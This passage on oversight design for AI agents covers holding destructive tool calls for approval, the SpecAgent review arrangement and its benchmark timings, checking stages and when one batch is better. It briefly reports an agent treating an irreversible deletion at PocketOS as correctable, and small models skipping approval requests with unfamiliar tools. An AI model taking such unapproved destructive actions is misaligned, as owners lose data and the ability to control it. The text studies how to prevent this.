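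Prepared work can also become outdated. If a customer changes their telephone number during the review, copying in the agent's correction would restore the old one. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem by running early actions in isolated copies of the environment and keeping a result only if both the action and the starting state match what the agent actually needs. For the customer list, a program could compare each record with the version the agent started from and skip any that had changed.

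### Holding back only outward effects

Many actions don't need a pause. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool by its effect. Some tools only calculate or read, and others write something that a later action can correct, such as a calendar entry. Destructive tools delete data, contact other people or move money, which can't be undone. An agent can run many harmless calls in one turn, but it has to propose a destructive one and wait for the user.

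*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecAgent, a fast version of this arrangement. A small model does the routine work and reads whatever it needs. When it tries to change something, the system holds the action while a much larger model reviews the steps leading up to it. The larger model accepts the steps before the first mistake and corrects the mistaken step.

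On simulated customer service tasks for an airline, SpecAgent took 126 seconds per task, compared with 305 when a large model did everything, and both succeeded 86% of the time. On tasks for a shop, SpecAgent took 88 seconds and succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 162 seconds and 88.6% for the large model. Most of the time saved comes from using a small model for routine steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking less often, but it does show that a review before each change doesn't have to make an agent slow. On longer business tasks, however, SpecAgent closed only 44% of the gap between the small model's success rate and the large one's.

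Some companies already use a simple form of this rule. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who runs Claude Code in auto mode but has set it not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each call by hand when a session touches production systems.

The method depends on correct labels. An agent may treat a command as correctable when it is not, as happened with the deletion at PocketOS. Kovalenko and Redchych also found that small models trained to ask before destructive actions did so much less often with unfamiliar tools. The software around the model should therefore enforce the pause. Held actions can also pile up. If an agent drafts 10,000 emails and a person releases them all with one click, the emails go out in a single batch again. The owner still has to release them in stages, or at least inspect a random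 sample first.

### Longer stages after clean results

Clean results can justify fewer checks, both later in the same run and the next time the agent uses the same method. How much they justify depends on the quality of the checks. Suppose that one method in ten has the 2% fault. After clean checks at 10 and 110 records, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the fault is still there:

| Share of faults the checks notice | Remaining chance of a fault |
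|---|---|
| All | 1.2% |
| 89% | 2% |
| 13.6% | 9% |

The risk falls to about an eighth of its original level if the checks are perfect, but hardly falls if they are poor, because a careless reviewer would probably have approved the records even if they were damaged. An owner who lengthens stages after every approval would then be lengthening them because the reviewer was inattentive. Planting a few damaged records in the test data would show how reliably the reviewer catches them.

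Even a remaining 1.2% risk of the fault justifies the third check, which costs $5. The fault would cause about $3,600 of damage across the last 8,890 records, so the check prevents about $42 of damage on average.

The stages should start small again if the agent writes a new script or the list comes from a different country.

### When a single batch is the better choice

If the owner can easily undo the whole job, pauses prevent little harm. Suppose someone can restore the entire customer list for $30 worth of time, before anyone uses the damaged records. A fault then costs about $30, however many records it affects, so three checks at $5 each are worthwhile only if more than half of all methods are faulty. One careful check at the end is enough if it happens while the backup is still usable. Nuro's agents, for example, work overnight, and a person reviews their proposed code changes in the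 morning.

Some operations should happen completely or not at all, like the password change that five programs depended on. Any check should happen after the result is ready but before it takes effect. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested interrupted tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, and found that stopping at that point left the original state intact.

Urgency can also justify making a repair in one batch. Suppose an attacker has stolen the access keys to 10,000 accounts and is doing $500 of harm a minute. An agent can replace the keys, but its method might have a fault that locks out 2% of customers, at a cost of $20 each. Pausing for three five-minute checks would allow another $7,500 of harm, while the fault would cost $4,000, so the batch is better even if the fault is certain.

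CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both exempted whole classes of changes from staging so they could release them quickly, and both caused large outages. Even when a change is urgent, there is usually time for a very short check. Replacing ten keys first and testing them automatically for ten seconds would allow about $83 of further harm, but it could reveal a fault that would otherwise lock out all 10,000 customers and cost $200,000.

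Short pauses don't help if the harm appears only after the job is over. For example, complaints about a wrong tax rate on invoices may take weeks to arrive. If the company can't wait that long after the first ten invoices, it is better off using the fifteen minutes of checking before the job starts to have an accountant recalculate a sample.
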